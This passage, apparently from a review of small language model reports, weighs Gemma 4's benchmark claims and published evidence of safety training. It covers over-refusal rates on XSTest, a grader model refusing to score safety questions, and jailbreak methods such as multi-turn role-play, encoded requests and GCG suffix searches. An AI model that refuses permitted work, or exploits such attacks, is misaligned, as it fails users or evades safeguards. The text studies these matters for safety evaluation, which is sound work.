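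A reader can check whether the new report omits benchmarks that were in the developer's previous report or that most rivals report. An omission doesn't prove that the model scored badly, but outsiders testing the model could start with those benchmarks.

### Does Gemma 4 E2B match Gemma 3 27B?

In the Gemma 4 report, Google DeepMind says that E2B "roughly matches Gemma 3 27B performance with 10x less parameters". The main results table has scores for both models on 15 measures. E2B leads on ten, trails on four and ties on one.

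| Benchmark | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B | E2B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 60.0 | 67.6 | −7.6 |
| MMMLU (MMLU in many languages) | 67.4 | 70.7 | −3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 42.4 | +1.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 38.0 | 32.0 | +6.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.0 | 29.1 | +14.9 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 37.5 | 20.8 | +16.7 |
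| τ²-bench, airline (customer service) | 31.0 | 39.0 | −8.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail (customer service) | 34.6 | 6.6 | +28.0 |

"Roughly matches" is a fair and even modest summary of the whole table, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is worse on broad tests of knowledge and much better in mathematics and programming.

**Thinking mode.** One likely reason for this pattern is that E2B used thinking mode, which Gemma 3 27B doesn't have. The report's readers could easily miss this because the caption says all models are in thinking mode unless the table states otherwise, and the Gemma 3 column has no label. On the model card, Google DeepMind labels the same column "no think".

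Extra reasoning helps most on problems that take several steps, which is where E2B has some of its largest leads. Gemma 3 can show its working in an ordinary reply, but E2B's training taught it to reason at length before answering. Sebastian Raschka points out in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that Google's comparison therefore can't separate the effects of architecture, data and training.

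The report does compare the two models without thinking on tests of long documents, and E2B is behind on four of the six measures. On RULER, a retrieval test, E2B scores 83.0 with 32,000 tokens of text, against 91.1 for Gemma 3. With 128,000 tokens, E2B is ahead by 70.4 to 66.0. These results don't measure how E2B would do in mathematics without thinking, but they don't suggest that it generally matches Gemma 3 when neither uses thinking. Running E2B on the main benchmarks with thinking switched off would show whether it does.

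**Parameters.** The "10x" figure depends on which of E2B's parameters count. The report divides them as follows.

| Part of E2B | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Main network | 1.87 billion |
| Ordinary token embeddings | 0.40 billion |
| Per-layer embeddings | 2.34 billion |
| Image and audio encoders | 0.46 billion |

The first two rows add up to the "effective" 2.3 billion parameters, and all four add up to about 5.1 billion. Gemma 3 27B is about 12 times as large by the effective count but only about 5 times as large by the total.

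The effective and total parameter counts are both useful. The per-layer embeddings are lookup tables that add little computation, and Google says in its launch post, *Gemma 4*, that the small effective footprint saves memory and battery life. The effective count is therefore a reasonable guide to the resources needed to run E2B. But the model learned the tables' contents in training and uses them to answer, so the total count is the better measure of how much information its weights can store.

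The choice also affects the memory figures. Google DeepMind lists 4.6 gigabytes for E2B's text weights at 16-bit precision, which is the size of 2.3 billion parameters. With the per-layer embeddings, the figure would be 9.2 gigabytes. A phone can keep the embeddings in storage instead of working memory, but the user still has to download them.

Parameter counts also don't reflect how many tokens a model writes while reasoning. E2B needs roughly a twelfth as much computation per token as Gemma 3 27B, but it may write many more tokens. Qwen3-1.7B, another small reasoning model, averaged about 18,000 tokens per AIME 2026 problem in the runs described earlier. If E2B wrote that much, it would use about as much computation as Gemma 3 27B writing 1,500 tokens. E2B could therefore lose much of its computational advantage on hard problems.

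E2B's 16.7-point lead over Gemma 3 on AIME could be due to chance, because the test has only 30 questions. If each model had taken it once, the standard errors would be 8.8 points for E2B and 7.4 for Gemma 3. The standard error of the gap would be √(8.8² + 7.4²) = 11.5 points, so the lead would be about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally able models would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

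The scores suggest that each model was run on the test more than once. A score of 37.5% on 30 questions would mean 11.25 correct answers, which is impossible in one run. All six AIME scores in the table fit an average of four runs, or 120 answers per model. E2B would then have 45 correct answers and Gemma 3 would have 25.

The benefit of four runs depends on how much of the variation comes from the answers. In Sida Wang's model of typical tests, about half of the variance in one model's score comes from the answers and half from the questions. On that assumption, four runs would reduce the standard error of the gap to 9.1 points, making the lead 1.8 standard errors. Comparing the models question by question could raise that to nearly 3 if mostly the same questions are hard for both. Confirming this would require the results for each question.

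E2B also leads in programming, so its advantage on hard reasoning problems is probably real. Better statistics would strengthen the conclusion that E2B with thinking beats Gemma 3 without it, but they couldn't separate the effect of thinking mode from that of better training.

The MMLU-Pro result is much more certain, because that test has about 12,000 questions and a 7.6-point gap is roughly 12 standard errors. On GPQA Diamond, the one-point lead is only two questions out of 198, so the models could be equally able, or either could be ahead by several points. To show that two models match, a developer should decide in advance how large a difference would still count as a match, then show that the range of plausible differences falls within that limit.

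Google DeepMind could defend the comparison by saying that most users care about the best result they can get from each model. Thinking mode is part of E2B, and switching it off to match the older model would handicap E2B. Someone whose phone can't hold a 27-billion-parameter model gains a lot if a much smaller one can do similar work. There is also some independent evidence of progress between the generations. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored E4B, the next model up from E2B, at 19 points and Gemma 3 27B at 10 on a combined index of several tests.

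This is a good defence of the claim as advice to users who can wait for the reasoning, but a phone that allows only a minute for each answer may stop E2B before it finishes. It is a weaker defence of the claim as evidence that developers can now fit the ability of a 27-billion-parameter model into 2.3 billion parameters. That comparison would need similar limits on how much the two models write, and a parameter count that includes the lookup tables.

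Users who want the best available model also need a comparison with a current rival. Gemma 3 27B is the only model from outside the Gemma 4 family in the report's main results table, and it belongs to the previous generation. Qwen3.5-4B is closer to E2B in total size, and its three published IFBench scores range from 41.4 to 59.2, all higher than E2B's 38.0. Those scores come from different testers, so they don't prove that Qwen's model is better, but they are a good reason to test the two side by side.

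## What evidence do reports give that safety training worked?

A developer can show that safety training worked by comparing the model's responses to the same harmful prompts before and after the training, using prompts that the training did not include. The developer should also report the trained model's over-refusal rate.

Developers of small models publish very different amounts of evidence that their safety training worked. The fullest account for Phi-3 is Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), a separate paper from the technical report. The phi-4 and Gemma 4 technical reports each cover safety results in a short section. A much smaller team at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing went further. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese, including the attempts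 that failed.

| Published evidence | Phi-3 | phi-4 | Gemma 4 | Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Over-refusal rate | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Results before and after safety training | On red-team prompts | No | No | On held-out prompts |
| Scores for other developers' models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of test prompts | For public tests | No | No | Yes |
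| Confidence intervals | No | No | No | Yes |

### Phi-3's break-fix cycle

Microsoft trained the Phi-3 models for safety in repeated rounds, which it calls a "break-fix" cycle. Each round has five stages.

1. The developers assemble safety data. They adapt public datasets, in some cases having GPT-4 write new responses, and add examples that target weaknesses the red team has found.
2. They mix this data with ordinary training examples and use it in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
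3. They run safety and quality tests on the resulting versions and choose the most promising ones.
4. Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks those versions.
5. The developers use the test results and the red team's findings to decide what the next round of training should fix.

The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. The first asked directly for harmful content, either in a single message or through GPT-4 playing a persistent user. The second used published jailbreaks, disguised requests with simple codes, or started with innocent questions and gradually escalated. Software scored many of the responses, and people checked and corrected the scores.

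After several rounds, Microsoft compared models with and without the safety training on prompts the red team had used. On average, the safety-trained models produced 75% less harmful content. Microsoft notes that the harm rates in this test are higher than ordinary users would see, because the red team designed the prompts to provoke harmful responses.

Repeated attack and repair is a good way to find faults, but the 75% figure is hard to interpret because the same red team's findings had shaped the training data. For example, a test might have 100 prompts, 80 using attacks that the training covered and 20 using other attacks. If harmful responses fell from 32 to 2 in the first group and stayed at 8 in the second, the total would fall by 75%, from 40 to 10, but the model would be no safer against attacks it didn't train on.

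Such an extreme case is unlikely, because Microsoft's red team worked independently of the developers and its harm categories didn't necessarily match those in the training data. But Microsoft doesn't say whether it kept any of the test prompts, or close variants of them, out of training. A fairer test would use prompts from a second red team whose findings never reached the developers.

One of Microsoft's results suggests that its safety training didn't protect against every attack. According to the technical report, Microsoft used the same red-teaming process and safety datasets for Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger model released in August 2024. The red team then tested the model in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but role-playing over several messages got it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech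 in all four languages. Microsoft published this finding even though it weakens the case for its method.

The technical report also has a cleaner before-and-after comparison, for the image-reading model Phi-3.5-Vision. Microsoft tested versions with and without safety training on three benchmarks scored out of 10. Safety training raised the score from 4.66 to 9.10 on VLGuard, from 3.56 to 5.44 on RTVLM and from 7.06 to 8.16 on an internal test. The first two benchmarks are public, so an outsider could repeat those tests. The gains are probably larger than they would be on unfamiliar prompts, because Microsoft built training data to cover harm categories it had identified in these public and internal benchmarks. The report also gives no over-refusal rate for this model.

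### Phi-3 on XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures both kinds of mistake, answering harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts made with small edits to the safe ones, such as replacing the Python process with a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" would refuse both versions.

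The table shows how Phi-3 and competing models did on XSTest and two other tests in the same paper. The jailbreak column gives the share of conversations that Microsoft scored as at least slightly harmful, and the ToxiGen column measures how well a model detects hate speech.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful in jailbreak test | ToxiGen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
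| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% | 12.3% | 76.4% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% | 11.1% | 85.5% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 1.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% | 15.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% | 13.0% | Not given |

Phi-3-mini clearly learned to refuse. Its refusal rate was 75%, up from 1.5% for Phi-2, the previous generation. Microsoft's *Phi-2* (2023) describes Phi-2 as a base model that had no instruction tuning or training on human feedback. The two models differ in other ways too, but general improvements in ability would hardly explain such a large increase.

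Phi-3-mini was much worse than Llama-3 at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. It refused 58 of the 250 safe prompts, while Llama-3 refused 6. That gap is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Llama-3 also refused more of the unsafe prompts, 163 to 150, but that gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the two models may be equally likely to refuse harmful requests of this kind.

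Microsoft used its safety benchmarks, including XSTest, to compare candidate versions of Phi-3. This should have improved Phi-3's scores, which makes its high over-refusal rate more credible. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing that rate, but it describes Llama-3 as only "slightly" better than Phi-3-medium, even though Phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts as Llama-3. The main technical report also omits the XSTest results, so it gives no figure for over-refusal.

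The percentages depend on how a tester identifies refusals, and Microsoft doesn't explain its method. Röttger and colleagues used three methods to classify the same Mistral-7B-Instruct responses to unsafe prompts. People found full refusals in 23.5% of the responses and partial refusals in another 12.5%. Software that searched for phrases such as "I cannot" found refusals in 7.5%, and GPT-4 found them in 27.5%. Microsoft's figure for Mistral 7B is 4.0%, which is closest to the phrase search result, though Microsoft may have tested a different version or used a different prompt. If Microsoft also used a phrase search and it missed refusals in unusual wording, the true refusal rates of all seven models could be higher.

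A system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, can also change refusal rates. When Röttger and colleagues added one telling Mistral to behave safely, full refusals rose from 23.5% to 87.5% on unsafe prompts and from 0.8% to 9.6% on safe prompts, without further training. A reader therefore needs to know what system prompt the tester used before attributing a refusal rate to training.

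XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses, but a good score is limited evidence that a model is safe in general. The prompts are single English questions with no jailbreaks. Röttger and colleagues wrote the unsafe prompts mainly to catch models that do well on the safe ones by answering everything, and they warn that the unsafe prompts are not a comprehensive safety test.

### What does Microsoft's jailbreak test measure?

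In Microsoft's internal safety tests, GPT-4 converses with the model and tries to draw out harmful content. GPT-4 then grades the responses for severity, from 0 (harmless) to 7 (severe). The jailbreak result is the share of conversations graded 1 or higher.

This test barely separates Phi-3-mini, which had safety training, from Phi-2, which had none. Phi-3-mini had a harmful result in 12.3% of conversations and Phi-2 in 15.0%, even though their refusal rates on unsafe XSTest prompts differ by more than 70 points. Microsoft doesn't give the number of conversations. A gap of 2.7 points would be statistically significant only with about 1,240 conversations per model, assuming the conversations were independent.

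One reason for the small gap is that a model can fail to refuse without doing what the user asked. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore labels refusal and harm separately when testing models on XSTest. Phi-2 may have lost track of the conversation or given a useless reply, either of which would count as harmless. Its training data may also have made it less likely to write offensive text. Microsoft reported that Phi-2 did better on toxicity and bias than some open models that had received safety training.

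The scoring may also hide real differences. A grade of 1 counts the same as a grade of 7, so a model's score could stay the same even if it gave fewer severely harmful responses and more mildly harmful ones. The topics also vary. Abdin and colleagues, who used the same benchmark for phi-4, list step-by-step illegal advice and violence against real people alongside popular conspiracy theories and leaking 100 words of the model's guidelines.

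The difference between Phi-3-mini and Phi-2 is clearer on some of the other internal tests. When GPT-4 asked for a continuation of harmful content, Phi-3-mini produced a response with a severity of at least 3 in 0.7% of cases, against 2.9% for Phi-2. But on a test of reproducing protected material such as song lyrics, both models failed 24.0% of the time. Microsoft says the Phi-3 models were better than or comparable to their rivals in all five tests. That description is too favorable to Phi-3-mini, whose score for making statements unsupported by the text it was given was nearly twice as bad as Llama-3's (0.603 against 0.328).

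A low score on the jailbreak test is poor evidence that a model has learned to refuse, because a model without refusal training can score almost as low. A researcher choosing a model for a study of refusals would learn much more from the XSTest results.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

Two of the public benchmarks in the Phi-3 safety paper mostly test whether a model can recognise harmful material. ToxiGen is a large set of machine-written statements about groups of people, and in Microsoft's version a model scores well by detecting which statements are hateful. DecodingTrust tests, among other things, whether a model can identify stereotypes and immoral behaviour. Its privacy section tests the model's own behaviour by measuring how often the model includes personal information in its responses.

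The earlier table shows that a model's ability to recognise toxic text can have little to do with whether it refuses unsafe prompts. Gemma 7B had the lowest ToxiGen score of the six models tested, slightly below Phi-2, but refused 95.5% of unsafe XSTest prompts. A model can also recognise hate speech perfectly and still write it on request. Microsoft says the DecodingTrust scores reflect performance on tasks such as detecting harmful content, not what a model generates. Llama-3, the strongest rival on XSTest, is missing from both sets of results.

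The same prompts can test a model's behavior if the tester scores its replies instead. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does this with ToxiGen, using a judge model to label each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. Readers therefore can't tell what a safety score measures from the benchmark's name alone, and the report also needs to include what the model did and what the tester counted.

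Microsoft measured refusals in its later multilingual models, using about 2,800 malicious prompts in each language. Phi-3.5-mini refused 88.1% of them in German but only 60.0% in Japanese, so the English safety results are a poor guide to how the model behaves in every language it supports. The test contained no safe prompts, so it can't show whether the model would also have refused more safe prompts in German.

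### phi-4's safety results

Abdin and colleagues report phi-4's results on the five internal tests, but not on XSTest or any other test of over-refusal. Phi-4 had the best jailbreak score in the table, with harmful results in 7.3% of conversations. It also had the worst score for continuing harmful content, at 3.6%, compared with 1.3% for Llama-3 and Gemma. In the earlier paper, Phi-3-medium, which has the same number of parameters as phi-4, scored 1.0%, and even Phi-2 scored 2.9%. Abdin and colleagues include phi-4's 3.6% score but don't discuss it.

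These comparisons are hard to weigh because the older models' scores in the phi-4 report seem to come from the Phi-3 paper. For Mistral 7B (version 0.1), Gemma 7B and Llama-3 8B, the figures for all four kinds of harmful content are identical in both documents. On the fifth test, which measures whether responses stick to the information provided, a higher score means a worse response in the Phi-3 paper but a better one in the phi-4 report. Subtracting the Phi-3 paper's scores from 5 gives the phi-4 report's scores for all three models, after rounding.

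However, the documents name different judges. Microsoft used GPT-4 for Phi-3, while Abdin and colleagues say that GPT-4o both held the conversations and graded them. New conversations and a new judge would almost certainly have changed at least some of the figures. Most likely, Microsoft reused the old scores and tested only phi-4 with GPT-4o, though one of the descriptions could also be wrong.

If Microsoft did reuse the scores, the table compares models that faced different attackers and judges. A judge that was stricter or more lenient across all tests can't explain phi-4's results, because phi-4 had the lowest rate of harm on one test and the highest on another. But GPT-4o could, for example, have been a weaker attacker in the jailbreak test or a stricter judge of continued text. Microsoft could settle this by rerunning phi-4 and at least one older model with the same version of GPT-4o.

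Abdin and colleagues describe phi-4's red teaming but don't report how often attacks succeeded. They say that Microsoft's red team spent two weeks on the model, found several risky behaviours that led to more safety training, and saw "strong defenses" against jailbreaks and other attacks. The team also used GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Strings that the team created using Phi-3-medium didn't work on phi-4. This is weak reassurance for a model with public weights, because an attacker can run the same search on phi-4 itself.

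Safety examples made up only a small part of phi-4's preference training. They shared a category with examples meant to discourage invented facts, and that category accounted for about 1% of the pairs in the first DPO round and 5% in the second. Because these shares are small, the large benchmark gains from DPO are no evidence about safety. The safety training may still have been adequate, since a model may need relatively few examples to learn to refuse.

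### Gemma 4's claims without figures

Google DeepMind reports "major improvements in every category of content safety" over earlier Gemma models, while keeping unjustified refusals low. Its safety policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The developers used automated and human evaluations and tested the models without external safety filters. That was the right choice for downloadable models, because many users will run them that way.

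The report gives no rates, and it doesn't name the safety tests, give the number of prompts in them or define an unjustified refusal. A reader can't tell whether violations fell from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, or whether "low" means that the model refuses 1% of safe prompts or 15%. The difference matters because the first Gemma refused more than a fifth of the safe prompts in Microsoft's XSTest run. Google DeepMind may well have strong evidence for its claims, but outsiders would have to run their own tests to check them.

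Even developers of very small models can publish a simple count of refusals. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a 28-million-parameter model that starts a reply on the device while a much larger model in the cloud prepares the rest. Its developers gave it 80 prompts that it shouldn't answer and counted only explicit refusals. The small model refused 31, and the larger model steered another 33 to a harmless reply. Eighty prompts are too few for fine comparisons but enough to show that the small model isn't safe on its own.

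### What a small team published about Manacá

Menezes and colleagues first tried using DPO to teach Manacá to refuse harmful requests. They made two attempts on the previous version and one on the new version, but none stopped the model from complying.

In the second attempt, the team used pairs in which the model's own harmful answer was the rejected response and a refusal was the preferred one. By the end of training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly. The average reward margin, DPO's measure of how much training raised the preferred response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, was 1.03. But the model refused none of 16 harmful prompts that weren't in the training data.

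DPO's formula helps explain how both results can be true. The margin is β × (the gain in log-probability of the preferred response − the gain of the rejected one), and the team set β to 0.1. A margin of 1.03 therefore means a difference of 10.3 between the two gains, so the odds of the refusal relative to that one harmful answer had risen about 30,000-fold. But the training compared the refusal with only that answer, and the model can comply in many other ways. A refusal that was extremely unlikely before training can become thousands of times more likely and still almost never appear.

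DPO can still work for safety. Microsoft combined it with supervised fine-tuning on refusals, and the second attempt at Manacá lasted only 153 training steps. A developer's training curves can't replace tests of what the model writes.

Menezes and colleagues succeeded with supervised fine-tuning on 1,539 refusals, mixed with examples of helpful answers and general data. They needed three rounds to get the mixture right. In the first, general data made up about 11% of the examples, and the model refused all 16 harmful test prompts but also half of the 34 safe ones. Raising that share to about 48% and adding more examples of helpful answers cut refusals of safe prompts to 11.8%, and the model still refused 15 of the 16 harmful prompts.

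The team then trained six versions in which only the share of general data changed, from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then increased to 11.8% at 60%. The overall fall is probably real, but the final increase is two prompts out of 34, and Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that it could be noise.

For the final comparison, the team expanded its tests to 218 harmful and 184 safe prompts and ran four other Portuguese models on the same prompts. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

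| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 | 97.2% (94.1–98.7) | 9.2% (5.8–14.3) |
| Tucano2-qwen-1.5B | 70.6% (64.3–76.3) | 9.2% (5.8–14.3) |
| Tucano-1b1 | 15.1% (11.0–20.5) | 14.1% (9.8–19.9) |
| Tucano-2b4 | 14.7% (10.6–20.0) | 21.2% (15.9–27.7) |
| TeenyTinyLlama-460m | 3.2% (1.6–6.5) | 5.4% (3.0–9.7) |

Before its safety training, Manacá refused only about 1% to 3% of the harmful prompts. The increase in refusals after training is far too large to be due to chance, and the phi-4 and Gemma 4 reports include no such before-and-after comparison. In paired tests, Manacá also refused significantly more harmful prompts than each of the other four models. Three of those models refuse so rarely that beating them means little, so the comparison with Tucano2-qwen matters most.

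The pairing also shows that Manacá and Tucano2-qwen each refused 17 safe prompts but had none of those prompts in common. Two models with equal over-refusal rates can therefore inconvenience completely different users.

The 97.2% figure comes from a simple rule that flagged 212 of 218 responses as refusals. Menezes and colleagues read the other six and found four refusals worded differently and one harmful response, so they put the true rate of harmful compliance at 1 in 218. They don't explain the sixth response. They also don't describe a similar check of the 212 flagged responses, so a reply that began with an apology and then gave the harmful answer could have counted as a refusal.

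The paper reports no jailbreak tests either, so Manacá's high refusal rate applies to the kinds of harmful request in this test, not to deliberate attempts to get around its training.

The team also searched its training data for 13-word matches with 15,026 benchmark items. It found 73 matches, or 0.49%, and read them all. Many were standard legal phrases or old exam questions that websites had reposted. One law exam question had an almost word-for-word copy in the training data. The team found no matches for the safety or over-refusal prompts.

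That last result offers limited reassurance because the search seems to have left out the 1,539 refusals from the later safety training, where an overlap with the safety test would matter most. The search covered 294,223 lines, which is exactly the number of general instruction examples (291,223 for training and 3,000 for validation). A search for 13-word runs also can't match a harmful request shorter than 13 words. Because Menezes and colleagues released their data and code, an outsider can check this directly, which isn't possible for Phi-3.

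The team found another problem when it used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to grade answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Claude refused to grade answers to two of the six safety questions, whatever the tested model had written. The software left those questions out of the average without warning, so the safety score covered only four questions. The same fault affected all eight of the project's earlier result files for this test.

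Menezes and colleagues found no description of this exact problem in the research they reviewed, but Röttger and colleagues ran into a similar one in 2023. GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of Mistral's responses because they were so harmful, and Röttger's team counted all 11 as full compliance. Leaving them out would have removed some of Mistral's worst answers and made it look safer.

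## Do the safety claims hold up in independent tests?

Microsoft's safety claims for Phi-3 hold up better as comparisons with other small models than as assurances of safety. In the largest independent test of small models, Wang and colleagues found that the Phi-3 models resisted misuse better than most models of their size but still gave harmful responses in about a third of the tests.

### How 59 small models did

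The team tested 59 instruct models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, released between April 2023 and April 2025. It used 70 harmful questions, five for each of 14 risk categories. Eleven of the 12 methods were designed to get around the model's safety training, and the twelfth was to ask the question directly. The team used each model's official chat template, turned off random sampling and repeated every experiment five times. The judge model came from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark.

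Of the 59 models, 36 (61.0%) had an average attack success rate above 40% across 12 attack methods. When asked the questions directly, without an attack, 22 models (37.3%) gave harmful answers to more than half of them.

Those percentages depend on which models the team included. Seven of the 59 are versions of TinyLlama, and they account for six of the 22 that failed most plain requests. Some other models, such as Databricks's Dolly, seem to have had little or no safety training, so their failures don't contradict anything their developers claimed. The results for individual models are more useful for checking a claim.

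| Model | ASR, plain requests | Average ASR, all 12 methods | ASR, most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14.3% | 27.5% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 29.1% | 65.7% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 14.3% | 33.0% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | 39.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (for comparison) | 20.0% | 40.6% | 95.7% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B (v1.0) | 71.4% | 58.8% | 77.1% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B Chat | 75.7% | 68.0% | 84.3% |

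Phi-3-mini had the eighth-lowest average of the 59 models, lower than that of Qwen3-14B, which is almost four times its size. This supports Microsoft's claim that Phi-3 is at least comparable to its rivals on safety. But Phi-3-mini gave harmful answers to 10 of the 70 requests when they were asked plainly, and to 61 under the most effective method. A determined attacker who has downloaded a model can try every method, so the last column is a better guide than the average to what they could get.

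Wang and colleagues gave the models only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Phi-3-mini's resistance may come partly from a general tendency to refuse, since it refused 23% of the safe XSTest prompts in Microsoft's own tests.

With 70 questions, the standard error of an ASR near 50% is about 6 percentage points. The five repetitions do little to reduce it because they used the same questions. The gap between Phi-3-mini and TinyLlama on plain requests is far too large to be due to chance. The 13-point gap between Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 3B is about 1.9 standard errors, so the order of the stronger models is uncertain.

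The results also depend on which questions were asked. The categories come from several AI companies' usage policies and include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying as well as fraud and malware. Across all models and methods, ASR was highest for questions about government decisions (60.9%) and lowest for health consultations (17.5%). A developer may never have meant its model to refuse some of these requests, in which case a "harmful" answer isn't a failure of its safety training.

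However, the broad results don't seem to depend on this set of questions. When the team tested the models on plain requests from five other public datasets, the same model families did well and the same ones did poorly. On questions about crime, the models' scores correlated closely with those on a larger benchmark, SORRY-Bench (r = 0.94).

### Does size or training matter more?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a small model's robustness depends more on its training than on its size. Their rank correlations only partly support this. These correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that models with more of a given trait, such as size, tended to have a lower attack success rate (ASR).

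| | Plain requests | Average of all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.21 | +0.11 |
| Amount of training data | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| MMLU score | −0.71 | −0.33 |

On plain requests, the amount of training data and MMLU scores predicted attack success rate (ASR) much better than model size did. When ASR was averaged across all 12 methods, neither model size nor the amount of training data had a statistically significant correlation with it.

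The weak overall correlation with size also combines effects in opposite directions. Larger models did slightly better on plain requests but significantly worse against some of the elaborate attacks, with correlations of up to +0.50. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following the complicated prompts these attacks use.

None of these correlations can show what caused the differences. Newer models tend to have more training data and higher MMLU scores, and their developers may also have done more safety work. The significance tests also treat the 59 models as independent, although many are closely related.

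Comparing models within a series removes some of these differences.

| Series | Model sizes | ASR on plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 | 1.6B (two versions), 12B | 61% and 76%, 19% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 14B | 36%, 24%, 23%, 20% |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B, 1.8B, 4B | 11%, 53%, 11% |
| SmolLM | 135M, 360M, 1.7B | 49%, 69%, 71% |

StableLM 2 is the best evidence that larger models are safer. The 12-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to far fewer plain requests than either of the 1.6-billion-parameter versions. Its advantage was smaller across all 12 methods, with an average ASR of 51% against 63% and 68%. The other series don't show the same pattern. Qwen3 improved only slightly between 4 and 14 billion parameters, SmolLM got worse with size, and the middle Qwen1.5 model did far worse than both the smaller and the larger one. The StableLM gap could therefore reflect differences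 in training between the releases as well as size.

A stronger test changes a model's training but keeps its size the same. Wang and colleagues took three weak models with 500 million to 4 billion parameters and trained them to refuse adversarial prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%, so even models this small can learn to refuse many more attacks. However, one of the 12 attack methods still worked almost as well as before. The test included no safe prompts, so it's unclear how much more often the models refused harmless requests.

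Some training makes models less safe. For three models, the developers released one version after supervised fine-tuning and another after further training with DPO.

| Model | Average ASR before DPO | Average ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 55.7% | 62.7% |

The versions with DPO often began by refusing and then complied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusal. But Microsoft used DPO for Phi-3 and Phi-4-mini, which were among the more robust models, and included safety examples for Phi-3. A report that mentions DPO therefore provides little evidence about safety unless it also describes what the preference data contained.

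### Do refusals survive quantisation?

Quantisation can affect a model's refusals as well as its benchmark scores. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how four quantisation methods affected the safety of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Gemma. At its original 16-bit precision, Llama 2 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3%. The table gives its ASR after quantisation. AWQ compresses the weights without further training, while the other three methods also train the model, here on ordinary chat data.

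| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4-bit | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3-bit | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2-bit | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

Safety fell most in the versions below 4 bits, but even the 8-bit versions were much less safe than the original. This is surprising because 8-bit weights are usually very close to the 16-bit ones, so another difference between the original and quantised setups may have contributed.

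*Q-resafe* also reports an attack success rate of 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ version of Llama 2 in its main results. That figure comes from a harder test than the original model's 0.3%, so the two aren't comparable. On the harder test, the average rate over six settings was 24.6% for the original model and 36.4% for the 4-bit version. For Gemma, the average rose from 9.7% to 15.9% after quantisation. Quantisation made both models less safe, but by far less than the gap between 0.3% and 42.4%.

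Tests of smaller models don't show a consistent loss of safety. Wang and colleagues found that quantised versions of Qwen2.5 resisted attacks slightly better than the originals, and that AWQ, which had made Llama 2 less safe, helped the most. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a 2026 study of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, also found that the 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original. But its refusal rate for harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it may have been refusing more because of the style rather than because it was better at recognising harm. For Qwen3-4B, the refusal rate on these harmless prompts fell by 8.6 points.

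Averages can hide such changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often models refused XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The average refusal rate across all the models was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model from the same series. No model's rate changed significantly at 8 bits. A safety result for the original weights is therefore a poor guide to how a particular 4-bit version will behave, and a result for another model in the same series isn't much better.

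### What does ordinary fine-tuning do?

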